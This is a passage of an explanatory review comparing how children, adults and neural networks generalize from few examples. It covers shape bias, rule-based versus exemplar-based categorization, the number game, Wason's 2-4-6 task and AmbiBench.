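The features a network relies on also depend on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several kinds of pictures and found that those trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. This makes sense, since a field of wheat, for example, has no characteristic outline. A network with a strong, human-like shape bias might do worse at such tasks.

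### New names for new objects

The new categories in Qiu and Leong's experiment had made-up names. When one of the six pairs was labelled, the children did better on shape than on size, while the network did better on size. The full comparison of shape and size is below. "Easy" pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot, "hard" pairs obscured it, and guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs and feature | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
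|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Easy, size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Hard, shape | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Hard, size | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

The children's advantage on shape held up fairly well when the pairs were hard, but their performance on size fell to around chance. The network's weakness was instead on shape, which extra labels helped it learn from easy pairs but not from hard ones. The network's results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, so one unlucky set of starting weights does not explain them.

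The network's training history may explain more. Qiu and Leong mention no earlier training on photographs and leave pretraining to future work, so the network apparently began with random weights. The children had already spent years learning the names of things, most of which have characteristic shapes. The gap could therefore come from experience as much as from any difference in how the two learn. Feinman's earlier work with simple networks, which Qiu and Leong cite, supports this reading, since those networks developed a shape bias from only a few examples.

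Vision-language models, by contrast, have already learned from enormous amounts of text and pictures. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, gave three of these models almost the same puzzle as the dax one, using cubes and spheres. In a second task, the models learned one name and decided whether it covered objects that matched the named object only in shape or only in colour. In a third, they picked the odd one out from a group.

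The models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini, all since replaced by stronger ones) favoured shape overall. In the two naming tasks, their preference for shape was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions such as "a red cube". But in the odd-one-out task, Claude favoured shape more with descriptions.

The models also went by shape more often when the description put shape first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when it put colour first. Both versions contain the same facts, so a learner with a fixed preference for shape would treat them alike. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up on people's tendency in conversation to put the most useful information first. If so, the order served as a hint about what the speaker meant, and people might well use it the same way. Testing people on the same descriptions would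 show whether word order also affects how they generalize.

Whatever the explanation, a single shape-bias score would be misleading for such a model, because merely reordering the adjectives that describe a few examples in a prompt could change how the model generalizes from them.

### Where a name stops applying

All the network tests of shape bias so far measure which of two cues wins. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to the other question from 1988, which is how far an object can change before it loses its name. They created pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones, such as a chair, 30 blends, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing in the real world. They gave each one a made-up name, then used an image generator to alter it in up to 20 steps, for example by removing or adding parts, bending its shape or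 changing its texture.

Thirty native English speakers saw an original next to an altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that both could have the new name. They judged 800 pairs, with three ratings per pair. Five small or fast vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the same question. These models may not represent the strongest current systems.

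The same changes largely mattered to people and models. Both were least likely to extend the name when parts were added or removed, followed by when the shape was bent, while changing the colour had little effect. The correlation between their rankings ran from about 0.69 for the weakest model to above 0.9 for GPT-4o Mini, where 1 means an identical order. By this measure, the models had a shape bias much like the human one, and they applied it to objects they had never seen.

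However, by the tenth step of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, which means they rejected the name, while most of the models still gave ratings between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agreement).

A high rank correlation doesn't show that a model extends a name as widely as people do, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose people rate four increasingly bent versions of a dax 6, 3, 2 and 1, and a model rates them 7, 6, 5 and 3. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But if any rating above 4 counts as accepting the name, people accept it for one version and the model accepts it for three.

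Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, a thousand pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same new name. It most often answered 3, a mild disagreement, but answered 6 in 30% of cases. A person would give almost all such pairs a 1 or a 2. They ran this check only on Qwen2-VL, so it's unclear how much of the other models' behaviour this tendency explains.

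People also drew the boundary differently for familiar and unfamiliar objects. By the last step, they rated the unfamiliar ones about two points lower, while the models treated both much the same. Tür and colleagues suggest, drawing on psychology, that people think of familiar kinds as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A chair without its back is still a chair, so if the new word for a chair is "blomwich", it is still a blomwich. With an invented object, people have only its appearance to go on. The models seem to have relied on appearance in both cases.

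Another of the study's tests produced something like mutual exclusivity. The models saw several captioned pictures, one of which introduced the new name, and then captioned an altered version of the named object. They used the new name least for familiar things and most for invented ones. Tür and colleagues compare this to children's reluctance to accept a second name for something. The comparison is loose, because the prompt asked for the word that best described the picture, and "chair" is a reasonable answer even for someone who has accepted "blomwich" as another name. The people in the study did only the rating task, so there are no human results to compare with the models' captions.

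A preference for shape determines which of two objects gets a name when one of them must, but not whether the name fits either. A learner can therefore have the human preference and still apply the name far too widely or too narrowly. If asked to pick the daxes out of a mixed pile, one of these models would probably choose the best examples first, then many objects that most people would leave out.

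## Do networks learn categories by rule or by resemblance?

Suppose a learner has seen green circles called daxes, and purple circles and purple diamonds called feps. The learner could sensibly classify a green diamond in two ways. In what psychologists call rule-based generalization, the learner decides by the few features that define a category. Colour is the simplest condition that fits the labels, so the answer is "dax". In exemplar-based generalization, the learner compares the green diamond with the examples it remembers. This gives no clear answer, because the green diamond shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps.

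People categorize both by rule and by resemblance. In a 1991 experiment, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught people an explicit rule for sorting cartoon animals, but people still made more mistakes on new animals that closely resembled a remembered animal from the other category. The two methods can also suit different categories. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* describes two experiments, with 86 and 93 people, in which the same participants learned to sort sounds into both rule-based and information-integration categories. A simple rule separates rule-based categories, while information-integration categories require people to combine features in a way that is hard to put into words.

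### Three versions of the dax puzzle

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test to find out which method a learner uses. Its three training conditions all end with the green diamond. As before, colour is the true rule, so "dax" counts as correct.

| Condition | Labelled examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green circles (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | Either | Either |
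| Zero shot | Green circles (dax), purple circles (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green circles (dax), purple circles (fep), purple diamonds (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

The cue-conflict condition, which is the original puzzle, shows which feature the learner favours but not whether it categorises by rule or by resemblance. A rule-based learner could have learned a rule about either colour or shape, and for an exemplar-based learner, the test item shares one feature with each category.

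In the zero-shot condition, the learner must classify a green diamond without having seen a diamond before. A rule-based learner classifies it by colour, because all the examples have the same shape. An exemplar-based learner classifies it by its similarity to the examples, and it shares a colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps. Both learners call it a dax, so this condition only shows whether the learner has learned to use colour and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

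Only the partial exposure condition, which adds the purple diamonds, distinguishes a rule-based learner from an exemplar-based one. The purple diamonds fit the colour rule perfectly, so the rule-based learner's answer doesn't change. But they also resemble the green diamond, so the exemplar-based learner can no longer decide how to classify it.

The test yields two measures:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

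exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distracting feature, to 0.5, when it always follows the true one. An exemplar bias of zero indicates a rule-based learner, and higher values indicate more reliance on resemblance.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the distracting feature. They held back the reviews of one sentiment that contained the word and tested the network on those. Its accuracy was 19.7% after cue-conflict training, 84% after zero-shot training and 30.1% after partial exposure. Its feature-level bias was therefore 0.197 − 0.5, or about −0.30, which means "film" was easier for it to learn than sentiment. Its exemplar bias was 0.84 − 0.301, or about 0.54.

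The network scored much higher when its training data never included the word "film" than when the word appeared only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. But resemblance may not explain the whole drop. A learner that gave both features equal weight would have scored around 50% after partial exposure, so the network's heavier weighting of the word probably lowered its score further.

To check the measure, the researchers first applied it to models whose methods they already understood, using the version of the puzzle with points on a plane, which favours neither feature. A linear model, which weighs each feature separately and adds up the results, had an exemplar bias of zero. Adding a feature that combined the other two raised the bias, and adding a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero brought it back to zero. Gaussian processes, which predict a point's label from the labels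 of similar points, had a high exemplar bias, which grew as the researchers made the predictions depend more on close neighbours. Small neural networks fell in between. A network with 16 units relied on resemblance more than one with two units, but arranging 16 units in more layers made little difference.

The last test used a range of ResNets and photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "blond hair" and "mouth open". The networks' exemplar bias varied a lot between pairs of attributes, partly because some attributes were easier to learn than others. After allowing for these differences in difficulty, the researchers still found some exemplar bias. Network size made no clear difference.

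This bias can make extra data harmful. One ResNet learned to tell men from women using photographs that included no blond men. It classified 60% of blond men correctly when the training photographs included blond women, and 75% when they did not.

A simpler explanation is that blond hair had become correlated with being a woman in the training photographs. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this by training networks on a different mix of photographs with the same correlation, where accuracy hardly fell. However, by their formulas, that mix included some blond men, the held-out combination. Seeing a few of them would help a network however it learns categories, so this comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

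The evidence about people is also weaker than the evidence about networks, because Dasgupta and colleagues relied on earlier research about how people behave and did not give people the film reviews or the photographs. The experiments therefore don't measure how differently networks and people generalize on the same items.

### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can answer the dax puzzle differently depending on whether they learn it from the prompt or through training that updates their weights. The researchers gave small transformers the partial-exposure test, using lists of numbers instead of pictures so that neither feature had an advantage.

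When the transformers had learned the labels in their weights, they always answered by rule. To test learning from the prompt, the researchers first trained the transformers on sequences in which the examples at the start always revealed the label of the last item. Rules and resemblance worked equally well on these sequences, so the training favoured neither. The researchers then presented the partial-exposure examples in the same format. The transformers split their answers about equally between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would.

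Large language models behaved differently. The researchers described the objects in words to a model with 70 billion weights, using nonsense words as labels. Because the model might already favour one feature, they compared its answers with a baseline in which colour and shape were equally informative. In the baseline it leaned towards colour, unlike people naming objects. After partial exposure, it followed the truly informative feature more often than in the baseline, whether that was colour or shape, so it was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion generalized almost entirely by resemblance.

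Chan and colleagues suggest that training on language leads models to generalize by rule, because language combines a limited set of words in regular ways. To test whether training data could do this, they trained a small transformer on sequences that could only be solved by rule. It then also answered the partial-exposure test by rule when the test's examples were in the prompt. Making the small transformers bigger without changing their data did not produce this result.

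Networks that learn in their weights do not always learn rules. The small transformers did, but the film-review network and the ResNets relied heavily on resemblance. Chan and colleagues tested learning in weights only in small transformers, because testing it in a large language model would have meant controlling the model's training data and retraining it.

None of these experiments trained people alongside networks. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) did, with 530 people. Participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, and had to choose the number that went with the central picture. They could memorize each picture's number from the feedback, or they could notice that the ring always contained a copy of the central picture and that the right number was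 always three steps clockwise from it. Both methods gave the right answer on every training trial, so the task was underspecified.

The experimenters varied how often each picture came up. If the pictures are ranked from most to least common:

frequency of the picture with rank *r* ∝ 1 / *r*^α

When α is 0, every picture is equally common, and when α is 4, one picture accounts for 92% of trials. After training, the experimenters tested the two methods separately. New pictures required the "three steps" rule, while familiar pictures surrounded by an unhelpful ring required memory. Guessing would score about 10%.

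| Training | Test | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common pictures (α = 0) | New pictures | 85.7% | Nearly 100% |
| Equally common pictures (α = 0) | Memory | 7.3% | Chance |
| A few very common pictures (α = 4) | New pictures | 17.0% | About 10% |
| A few very common pictures (α = 4) | Memory | 97.4% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched methods at around α = 1. How often the pictures repeated did not affect people's scores at the end of training, so those scores did not show which method a person had learned. When half of the trials used equally common pictures and the other half a skewed mix, 34% of people and about 62% of transformers learned both methods.

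Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later were better at the rule than people who had the reverse order, and remembered the repeated pictures just as well. The transformers gradually lost the first method as they learned the second, whichever order they were trained in. So even if a network and a person respond alike to the same mix of examples, they may respond differently when the order of the examples changes.

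The apparent conflict between these results and those of Chan and colleagues comes from a difference in tasks. Here the transformers applied a rule when they used the prompt and relied on remembered examples when they used their weights. But the rule was about positions in the ring, so they could apply it only to what the prompt showed. Chan and colleagues studied how a transformer extends category labels it already has, whether from the prompt or from its weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used small transformers, most with only two layers, and they caution that scale and pretraining may change how a model chooses between methods.

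### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied the same contrast by measuring how hard people find different categories to learn. They used eight objects that were either triangles or squares, large or small, and black or white. They divided the objects into two groups of four and asked people to learn which group each belonged to. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that there are 70 ways to divide the objects, but only six if divisions that differ only in which feature plays which part are counted as the same.

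The error rates below come from a later replication, as reported in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024). People worked through the objects in blocks of 16 trials.

| Type | What decides the group | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| I | One feature, such as black or white | Near zero after four blocks |
| II | A combination of two features, such as black squares and white triangles against the rest | 3.2% on average |
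| III | A rule with exceptions | 6.1% on average |
| IV | Resemblance to a typical member, such as having at least two of "black", "square" and "large" | 6.5% on average |
| V | A rule with one exception in each group | 7.5% on average |
| VI | All three features together, with no useful shortcut | About 10.6% after 15 blocks |

People could have learned any of the six by memorizing eight labels. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* notes that researchers often take the differences in difficulty as a sign that people form something more abstract, such as a rule.

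In Type II, each object shares two features with only one other member of its own group, but with two members of the opposite group. A learner that weighted every feature equally and judged by overall resemblance should therefore find Type II harder than Type IV, where all the members of a group look like its most typical member. People in the classic experiments did better on Type II, apparently because they noticed that one feature was irrelevant and ignored it.

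People's advantage on Type II over Type IV is less firmly established than which types they find easiest and hardest. In 2013, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that the advantage depended largely on whether the instructions and materials encouraged people to look for verbal rules. A network that finds Type II harder than Type IV may still resemble people who aren't looking for a rule.

Claude 2, a language model from 2023, showed this pattern when Jagadish and colleagues gave it the task directly. It learned faster than people, making almost no errors on most types after three blocks, but it had more trouble with Type II than with Types III, IV and V.

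The researchers had more success using Claude 2 to write the training data for a much smaller network. They asked it for about 10,000 sorting problems people might meet in everyday life, such as judging whether food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. Like real datasets, the problems were noisy, only a few features mattered in most of them, and a simple weighted sum of the features usually gave the best answer. The researchers trained a small transformer to learn new problems of this kind from examples, a form of meta-learning, and then gave it the six types.

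The transformer's learning curves were much closer to people's than those of a similar transformer trained on artificial problems. Its mean squared difference from human error rates was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the other transformer. It learned Type I more easily than Type VI, and Types II to V at similar rates. However, it predicted individual people's answers only slightly better than an older psychological model. It best explained the answers of an estimated 43% of people, compared with 41% for the older model.

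The transformer's learning also progressed somewhat like people's. In another classic experiment, people first judged objects by their resemblance to each category's prototype, or average member, and later by their resemblance to individual examples. The transformer also shifted towards individual examples, but it relied on them from the second block of trials, while people took more than five blocks. In a third experiment, it sorted six of seven new objects as most people did and gave no clear answer for the seventh.

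*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on decision making, and found that language models used directly still fit people's behaviour less well. This suggests that a model can contain information about the problems people usually face without using it to generalize as people do. But these comparisons involve older models, and the transformer that did better is very small.

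### How language models extend familiar categories

In the six types, the learner sees examples from both groups. More often, people learn a category from its members alone. If someone lists four birds, a listener can usually name a fifth without hearing examples of things that aren't birds. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) investigates how language models do this.

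A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which encodes many of its features. Lepori and colleagues propose that when a model reads a list of birds, it takes the average of these representations and then strengthens the features that usually matter when things have something in common. For example, whether a word names a bird usually matters more than whether its second letter is a vowel. For a list of four words, this comes to:

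concept = **A** × (word₁ + word₂ + word₃ + word₄) / 4

**A** is a fixed table of numbers that determines how much to strengthen or weaken each feature. The claim is that a model uses the same table for every list, so it doesn't have to recompute which features are relevant each time.

The researchers tested this on five models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, using about a hundred familiar categories. They measured how the earlier words in a list changed a model's representation of the last one. A single fixed table predicted this change far better than a method that couldn't strengthen any features, and about as well as a more flexible method that could treat each list differently. The table also worked for categories they had left out when estimating it. When they added the predicted kind of change to a model's internal activity, the model became more likely to produce other members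 of the category.

This is closer to resemblance than to a search through possible rules, but the distinction is blurred because, if the table strengthens one feature enough, the model will behave as though it were following a rule about that feature. This might be how a language model can appear partly rule-based on the dax puzzle without searching through rules, though Lepori and colleagues did not test that.

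The proposal ignores the order of the words, which had a large effect on the models, and it beat the simpler method at predicting the words the models produced for only three of the five. It has not been tested on people or on unfamiliar categories such as dax, where it may do worse because it can only recombine features that the model already represents.

Knowing what belongs to a category also helps little without knowing when its usual features apply. People know that airplanes are fast, that red airplanes are fast too, and that airplanes with broken engines are not. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined whether language models learn this in pretraining. It used 199 pairs of categories and features, such as airplanes and "fast", and compared the probability a model assigned to the feature in different contexts. The models, from the Pythia and OLMo 3 families, ranged from 14 million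 to 32 billion weights.

The larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details but worse at using relevant ones. An irrelevant detail such as "red" left the expected ordering intact for 71.4% of pairs in the smallest Pythia model and 95.5% in two of the larger ones. The smallest model gave "fast" a higher probability after a helpful detail, such as strong engines, for 81.9% of pairs. The largest OLMo 3 model did so for 49.7%, no better than chance. Models of all sizes were about equally bad at telling an unhelpful detail, such as broken engines, from an irrelevant one.

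A large model therefore seems to apply something like a rule, "airplanes are fast", without enough regard to exceptions. Part of this could come from the measure, which depends on the next word. A model might predict "powerful" after "airplanes with strong engines are" and still answer yes if asked whether they are fast. However, when the researchers had another language model judge longer answers, its judgments agreed closely with the measure.

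Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million weights on simple children's stories with added facts about two invented categories, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. When the added text only repeated the fact, the model kept to it despite irrelevant details 90% of the time, but almost never strengthened it after a helpful detail. A mixture of plain statements, individual cases, exceptions and explanations worked best overall but produced the expected ordering only about half the time. The researchers did not give people the same test, so the ordering reflects their own expectations of someone who understands the categories.

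Few of these findings come from the strongest current models. The film-review network had only 20 units in its main layer, and Claude 2 is several generations old. The best reason to expect today's models to rely more on rules is that larger models did so in Chan and colleagues' experiments. This also fits a more recent study of number puzzles, *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025), which found that people move flexibly between rules and similarity, while language models rely more on mathematical rules. If the trend has continued, models may have gone from using too few rules to using too many.

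In a much broader comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 a set of 258 psychology experiments, some of them on learning concepts. Larger models matched people's average answers better, but even the best model accounted for only 59% of the variation in those averages on text experiments. By comparison, the answers of one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The match also varied widely between experiments on the same topic, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it would categorize a particular item, such as a green diamond.

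## Do networks infer the rule a person had in mind from a few examples?

In the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, players see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers follow it. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, but someone thinking of even numbers would be unlikely to pick four powers of two by chance, so "powers of two" seems a much better guess.

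The dax puzzle offered no such clue. Both of its rules predicted the labels equally well, so the posterior odds stayed equal to the prior odds. In the number game, the examples come from the rule itself. If the person draws them at random, a rule that covers *n* numbers gives each one a probability of 1/*n*, so for *k* examples:

P(examples | rule) = (1/*n*)^*k*

Among rules that fit, those that cover fewer numbers therefore do better. Psychologists call this the size principle.

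| Rule | Numbers covered | Likelihood compared with "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | About 4,800 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64, except 32 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | About 24,400 |

After only four examples, "powers of two" fits better than "even numbers" by a factor of (50/6)^4, or about 4,800. But leaving out 32 improves the fit by another factor of two, and the rule that covers only the examples fits best of all. Only the prior can stop a learner from choosing one of these narrower rules. If it makes "powers of two" 100 times as probable as "powers of two except 32", the odds after four examples still favour the plain rule by about 48 to 1.

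Strange rules that fit a few examples are easy to invent. For the single example 16, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) lists "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16" alongside "square numbers" and "numbers ending in 6".

### How people and models play the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn compared people's published answers for 255 sets of one to four example numbers with the answers of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They asked the model about every number from 1 to 100, ten times per set. When people saw a single number, such as 15, they extended the rule partly to nearby numbers and partly to numbers that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of 5. o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to a Bayesian model's as people's answers were.

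To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the Bayesian model and measured the distance between its predictions and the real answers, from 0 (identical) to 1. The version that best matched o1-mini, at a distance of 0.42, had no prior and chose the rule with the highest likelihood. That version was the worst match for people, at 0.66. It also explains o1-mini's caution, because after one example the rule with the highest likelihood is the one that covers only that example.

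These data give weaker evidence that people use the size principle, which involves reasoning about how the examples were drawn, than that they rely on a prior. A version of the Bayesian model that ignored the size of a rule came almost as close to people's answers as the best version (0.33 against 0.30).

### When the examples mislead

Someone who applied the size principle to Wason's 2, 4, 6 would guess "increasing intervals of two", but the rule was "increasing order". Of the 161,700 ways to choose three increasing numbers from 1 to 100, only 96 have intervals of two. If Wason had drawn his example at random, it would therefore have favoured the narrower rule by about 1,700 to 1. His students' most common mistake was a sensible first guess, and their main difficulty was discovering that it was wrong.

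*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule. Those who got it right at their first announcement had tested 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others. A student who suspects "intervals of two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" whether the guess is right or too narrow, while testing 5, 9, 40 distinguishes the two cases.

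Testing examples that fit one's guess is not always a mistake. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) draws on a 1987 analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that whether it is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the rule. If the guess is "increasing order" and the rule is "intervals of two", then 5, 9, 40 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is too broad.

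Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven language models 80 games each, counting the same model with and without written-out reasoning as two. Every game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of three and have the largest number in the middle. Each of the four was the hidden rule in some games, so a model had to run tests to find it. The weakest model found the rule within 45 turns in 6% of games, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 73%. Models that tested more sets that contradicted their guesses tended to succeed more often.

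However, a model can improve at the game without testing its guesses more critically. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that agreed with it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Prompts that psychologists had developed to make people consider counterexamples raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%.

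Bertolazzi and colleagues tested newer models, but no people, on a version that uses words in place of numbers. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", guess "vertebrates", and have to discover that the rule is "animals" by proposing something like an insect. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the rules within 20 turns, compared with 41% for the best model without extended reasoning. 27% of its tests fit its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for most models without extended reasoning.

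In both studies, the games reward players for doubting the obvious reading of the examples. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover from a misleading start when it gets feedback, but it is weak evidence of which rule the model would follow if it had to act on the first three examples alone.

### Longer rules and revealing mistakes

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested 389 people on 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats each number, turning 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A harder rule outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of the participants never worked it out, even with up to eleven examples.

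A language model can match people's overall progress on these lists if it searches for rules in several steps. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, had a model propose 64 rules in words, condense them to eight, and turn each into short programs. The model then revised programs that failed on the examples. As examples accumulated, this system solved about as many of the 100 rules as people did. GPT-4o and Codex, which had to write a program directly, solved fewer.

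However, people and the system may have solved different rules, even though their totals were equal. Also, in 37% of the trials where neither the 64 proposals nor the eight summaries contained the right rule, the final program still produced the correct output for the new list.

Rules for invented adjectives provide better evidence of a shared way of learning. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used an earlier experiment in which people learned which objects were "wudsy". The rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". The best existing models of people's answers were Bayesian ones with concepts such as "and", "or" and "not" built in. Loo and colleagues found that language models fit people's answers at least as well without having these concepts built in. The language models also seemed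 to infer different rules from the Bayesian models, so they were probably not just reproducing the Bayesian solution.

Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people's and models' mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers took a program that solved the puzzle and had a language model edit it until the program reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's wrong answers and 52–63% of those from two open-weight reasoning models.

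In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which matches the first two examples but not the third. Using the wrong feature like this was the most common kind of mistake for both people and models. Both also tended to follow rules that were too simple. The models simplified more when they had less time to reason.

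In a few mistakes, the inferred rule fitted every example but gave an answer for the new grid that the puzzle's author did not intend. These made up 1.7% of the human mistakes that the method could explain. For Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two models, the figure was 6.7% on a smaller set of puzzles.

Despite these similarities, people and models had trouble with different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between different models and settings. Geirhos and colleagues had found the same pattern in image recognition, where networks agreed with one another more than with people. Qwen3.5-27B also solved more of the puzzles at the first attempt than people did, 81% compared with about 60%. The most capable current models solve nearly all of them, which leaves few mistakes to compare with people's.

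### Higher accuracy is not a shared bias

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested directly whether people and models can work out which of two features a task is about. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six tasks, in which the learner labels sentences X or Y. If "The duck is in the canyon" is a Y, that could be because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor location. The tasks form three pairs, and every sentence in a pair carries both features:

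- whether the subject is human, and whether the location is indoors
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether it contains a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation

In the first experiment, the learner saw an instruction and two sentences, one labelled X and one labelled Y, and then labelled a third. The learner could not tell from the two examples alone which feature determined the label. An informative instruction named the feature, while an uninformative one replaced it with "[category withheld]". The researchers gave each model 720 prompts per type of instruction. They recruited a new person for every prompt, so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

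With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models tuned using human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including small ones with the same kind of tuning and large ones without it. With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except that people got every answer right on the negation task without being told to look for negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, find negation especially noticeable.

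In the second experiment, learners labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each. Each model again received 720 prompts. The researchers compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features, then is always right. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than people. People performed about as well as curie, a much smaller model without the tuning. Every learner fell well short of the oracle. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model superhuman, since people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

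A model could outperform people on this test without sharing their bias. The experimenters chose the relevant feature at random, so no fixed preference could help on average. A learner that always goes by negation when the two features conflict will be right every time if the task is negation and wrong every time if the task is proper nouns, so it averages 50%, the same as a coin flip. The oracle has no preference between the features, so a model could approach the oracle's score while moving away from the human bias.

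The human default may still be useful outside the experiment, where people don't choose tasks at random. Someone who labels "The director may not be in the film studio" may well have included "not" for a reason. A learner that notices the "not", as people do, would need fewer examples.

A third experiment shows that a model can learn to find the relevant feature without learning which one people favour. The researchers fine-tuned davinci, a large model without human-feedback tuning, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better on the first eight sentences. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. The model had apparently learned to keep two possibilities open, and this carried over to features absent from its fine-tuning.

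Accuracy and human-likeness can still rise together. Across the eleven experiments with reported accuracy in Wu and colleagues' CogGym, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%. The model's answers were most like people's in the experiments where its accuracy compared best with theirs. When people are mostly right, a model that makes fewer mistakes will tend to answer more like them.

### Which features models preferred, and what changed their minds

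Tamkin and colleagues built their sentences from templates, but *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary text, such as reviews. In one prompt, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. The label could therefore depend on the opinion or on the topic, and a positive restaurant review would show which one the model was using. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples, and the researchers tested each pair of features on 1,200 cases where the two features implied different labels.

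Si and colleagues compared davinci with text-davinci-002, a version with further training. Both had a strong tendency to classify reviews by opinion rather than by topic, length, punctuation or the use of particular words. When the task was to spot toxic comments, neither showed a clear tendency. The models differed when they had to compare two pieces of text, for example to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Davinci tended to go by superficial features, such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 usually went by meaning. The researchers suggest that text-davinci-002's further training may have included similar tasks.

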